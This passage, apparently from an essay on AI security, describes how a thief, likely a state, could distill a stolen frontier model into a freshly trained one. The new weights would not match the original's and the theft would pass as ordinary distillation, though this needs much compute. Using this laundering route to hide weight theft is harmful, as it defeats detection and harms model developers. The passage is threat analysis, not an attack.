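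The thief can also regain the open uses by distilling the stolen model into a new one trained from random starting weights. The new model's weights will not match the original's, and any similarity in their answers would look like ordinary distillation through a public service, which is a lesser offence. But distilling a frontier model well takes a great deal of computing power, and many of the states tempted to steal one are short of it.
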